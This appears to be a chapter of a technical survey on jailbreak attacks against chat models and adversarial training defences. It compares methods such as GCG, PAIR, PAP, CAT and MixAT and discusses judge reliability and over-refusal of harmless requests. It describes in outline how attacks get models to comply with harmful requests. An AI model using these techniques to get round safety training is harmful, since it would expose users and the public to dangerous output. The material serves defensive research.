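Unlike image classifiers, language models take text as input and produce text as output. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An attack on such a model, often called a jailbreak, alters the request so that the model complies. Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful reply. This rate corresponds to one minus robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger defence.

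### Why text changes the problem

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows which way to shift an embedding to raise a loss, but a small step in that direction almost never lands on the embedding of another token. An attacker who can only type text must therefore search through combinations of tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

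Text also has no agreed counterpart to the budget ε. A norm bound on an image defines precisely how hard the attacker's task is, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find no consensus on how to define that difficulty for language models. Counting changed words does not work well, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that tests of language models therefore do not limit how far the attacker can change the text. A limit is also less necessary for language models, because a model should refuse a harmful request however long or strange its wording, whereas a large change to an image can invalidate its label.

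Judging whether an attack succeeded is hard because a model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next, and people disagree about borderline replies. Human ratings cost too much for large tests, so most researchers use another language model as a judge.

Four perturbation models are common:

- Embedding perturbations shift each token's embedding by at most ε, usually in ℓ2 distance.
- Latent perturbations shift the numbers that later layers of the network compute.
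- Token perturbations change tokens or add a string of them to the request. The best-known attack of this kind is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient).
- Rewordings make the same request in different language. PAP uses a fixed list of persuasion strategies, while PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request repeatedly.

The first two are continuous, like changes to pixels, and require access to the network's internals. Anyone who can send text to the model can use the other two, which are discrete.

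### Training on embeddings instead of tokens

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on token perturbations found by GCG. For a harmful request x and a perturbation δ, it minimises the average of

> −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(helpful reply | ordinary request)

The first two terms make a refusal more likely and a given harmful reply less likely under attack. The third keeps the model from refusing everything.

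*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) keeps this loss but perturbs the embeddings. In its method, CAT, the attack takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply more likely. For models with seven billion parameters, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average size of an embedding.

This inner search does not maximise the whole training loss, because the perturbation that maximises the probability of the harmful reply need not minimise the probability of the refusal. The condition in Danskin's theorem therefore fails in general, even with a perfect search. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest a separate attack for the refusal term but leave it for future work.

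Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Its loss is

> ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h compares the trained model under attack with the original model on the plain request, and measures the rise in the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful reply. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training aims to multiply those odds by e², or about 7.4. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

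Embedding perturbations require less computation than token changes because the attack can follow the gradient directly. GCG has to try 512 candidates at every step to find a token change that works. For one training example, R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network, while CAT and CAPO need 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 299 times as many passes as CAPO. The difference in dollar cost is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, estimates that training a seven-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

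Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the network. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) treats embeddings as the first layer of hidden values and perturbs the values in later layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) chooses perturbations to elicit particular harmful replies. A LAT run costs about $8 by the same estimate.

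Robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to tokens. On Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without perturbations lowered it only to 67.5%, so most of the reduction came from the perturbations. A version with one attack step instead of ten lowered it to 7.5%. This last result is encouraging because one-step training has collapsed on images, but GCG also relies on gradients, so the test cannot rule out gradient masking.

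*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. For a simplified linear model, it derives a bound on the error under attacks on the original input. This bound shrinks as the perturbation budget in embedding space during training grows.

### Training on one kind, testing on another

Transfer to rewordings is less reliable. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

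*MixAT* gives the broadest comparison. It uses 40 of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and the table shows its results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" counts a request if the model complied with it in plain form or under at least one of six attacks. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Perturbations in training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
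|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | none | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | tokens | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | embeddings | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT | latent states | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| PAP-AT | rewordings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | rewordings or embeddings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
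| MixAT | embeddings, half on top of rewordings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | as above, plus tokens | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

As with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training on images, a model resists the perturbations it trained on better than it resists other perturbations. R2D2 withstood every GCG attack but failed on 65% of requests under PAP. The model trained on PAP rewordings failed on 55% under GCG and 2.5% under PAP. Which of these two defences ranks as more robust therefore depends on the attack.

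The LAT row may understate the method's robustness, because the MixAT developers trained this version themselves and found LAT hard to tune. On Llama3-8B, a published LAT model failed on 40% of requests under at least one attack, while their reproduction failed on 67.5%.

### What mixed training adds

DualAT and MixAT both combine rewordings with embedding perturbations. Write R(x) for the rewordings of a request and B(ε) for the embedding shifts within the budget:

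> DualAT: a rewording from R(x), or x plus a shift from B(ε)
>
> MixAT: a rewording from R(x) plus a shift from B(ε)

DualAT resembles union training on images. MixAT combines discrete and continuous perturbations in a single attack by starting the embedding search from a reworded request, which already has some adversarial effect. It does this for half of its training batches and starts from plain requests for the other half.

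On Zephyr, both combinations had a far lower any-attack rate than any single method. The further drop from 22.5% with DualAT to 15% with MixAT is less certain, because it is a drop from nine requests to six out of 40. A 95% confidence interval for MixAT's rate runs from about 6% to 30%. On Llama3-8B, the rate was also lower with MixAT, at 25% compared with 37.5% for DualAT.

MixAT also depends on generating attacks during training. Generating all the perturbations in advance on the original model raised the any-attack rate from 12.5% (15% in the paper's main results) to 25% on Zephyr, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B. Adding GCG to the training mix lowered the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr but raised the cost of a run from about $11 to $80.

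MixAT makes models considerably less helpful. It hardly changed Zephyr's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which went from 56.2% to 55.8%. But the share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 98.8% to 74.0% for Zephyr and from 98.0% to 40.0% for Llama3-8B. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, answered fewer than half after MixAT training. Every attack has a success rate of zero against a model that refuses everything, so a low rate means little without also testing whether the model answers harmless requests.

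Multiple-choice tests can fail to show that a model refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that testers often measure safety with the model's chat template, the fixed formatting that marks a conversation, but measure knowledge without it. When they added the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. It also answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that were grammatically similar to the harmful training requests.

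### A ranking that reversed

The ranking of R2D2 and CAT also reversed between two papers that used the same attack, PAIR. On Zephyr models, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a success rate of 60% against R2D2 (or 40%, according to their text) and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both tests used 40 HarmBench requests. R2D2 is a single published network, and a fall from 24 successes to three is too large to be sampling chance, so the attack's settings or the judging probably differed. The results are not enough to tell which.

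With images, a tester could keep the more damaging result for each model. For text, the same rule would give 60% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT and rank CAT as more robust, but it works only if every attack the judge counted as a success really was one.

### The attack objective

Most automated attacks on text maximise the probability of a fixed target reply, usually one that begins by agreeing to the request. Beyer and colleagues argue that this favours models that would naturally agree in different wording, because the target is harder to elicit from them. They found that several models with safety training, including ones trained with CAT and LAT, had extremely high losses on such a target even when the request was harmless. An attack on these models may therefore fail because of the target's phrasing rather than because the model resists harmful requests.

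The loss on this target is also not consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. A higher probability for the target does not guarantee a harmful reply, because a model can begin with the agreeable phrase and then refuse.

An attack can instead maximise the judge's score, which is closer to the real goal, but it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human raters. On the outputs of one attack that maximises a judge's score, a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies slightly worse than chance, compared with somewhat better than chance on the outputs of ordinary GCG.

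### Search budget and number of replies

Without a limit on distance, the main remaining limit is computation, which researchers seldom hold constant. Beyer and colleagues note that GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes per request, although GCG often succeeds with far fewer steps. They recommend comparing attacks at equal computation or equal success rates.

Small implementation details matter as much as they did in AttackBench. With GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of formatting, numerical precision and token filtering. On Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token lowered the success rate from 91% to 63%. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides a shared toolbox that includes 12 attacks, six datasets and 13 judges and records the computation each attack uses.

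The number of replies drawn per request also affects the results. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed reply. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. MixAT drew ten replies per request from its Llama3-8B model. More randomness hardly changed the average share of harmful replies, but it raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

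If each reply to a request independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 18% with ten replies and 87% with a hundred. Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies harmful, the chance of at least one false success is 63% with a hundred safe replies.

### The judge

Beyer and colleagues used two common judges to score 5.3 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. The gap between the judges' scores varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change how attacks and models rank.

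They also rechecked a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge had rated about 87.5% of o1's replies and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant lead. Human raters judged 92% and 90% to be safe, a difference that was not significant.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audits five attacks on four models, using 6,642 human ratings. An automated judge had already flagged all the replies as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, other automated judges were right little more than half the time. Using only flagged replies makes judges look worse than they would on all replies, because it leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

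Replies wrongly flagged as harmful can change how attacks rank. Best-of-N, which draws many replies and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, had the highest success rate in one comparison. It ranked last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This correction may understate Best-of-N's success if it produces several flagged replies per request, since only one has to be harmful.

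Judges also make the opposite mistake of missing harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing a reply's style could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that changes how a model writes can therefore look better or worse than it is. The human audit did not include adversarially trained models, so the size of this error for CAT or MixAT is unknown. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

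### What carries over from image classifiers

Combining attacks matters even more for text than for images. On Mądry and colleagues' image network, the strongest attack in AutoAttack did almost as well as all four together. On the CAT model in the table, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but the attacks together succeeded on 70%. Adaptive attacks are also still necessary, though Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer independent re-tests because these attacks take so much computation and human effort.

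An image attack that fails with an unlimited budget is faulty, but this check does not carry over to automated text attacks, which often fail even with no distance limit. GCG succeeded on only 47.5% of requests against Llama3-8B without adversarial training, so a low success rate may reflect a weak search. The check still works for embeddings, where Xhonneux and colleagues' unconstrained attack broke all their models. Guaranteed lower bounds on robustness are even harder to compute for language models than for large image networks.

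In embedding space, the robustness radius is the smallest shift that produces a harmful reply, but it gives little information about robustness to rewordings, which can lie far from the original request. Among variants of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value implies that this correlation was calculated from only four models, and GCG does not test rewordings.

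For token attacks, the length of the added string could serve as a budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Fu and colleagues in which training on strings of one length protected against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. String length also doesn't account for rewordings. Some researchers instead count the steps an attack needs, but that number depends on the attack as much as on the model, and a better algorithm would lower it.

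Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests that would make attacks on text easier to evaluate. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. The tester would then know that a successful input exists, and could check success without a judge. They concede that progress on such tasks might not transfer to real attacks. A test with a hidden key could miss rewordings, much as ℓp tests on images can miss changes of colour or weather.
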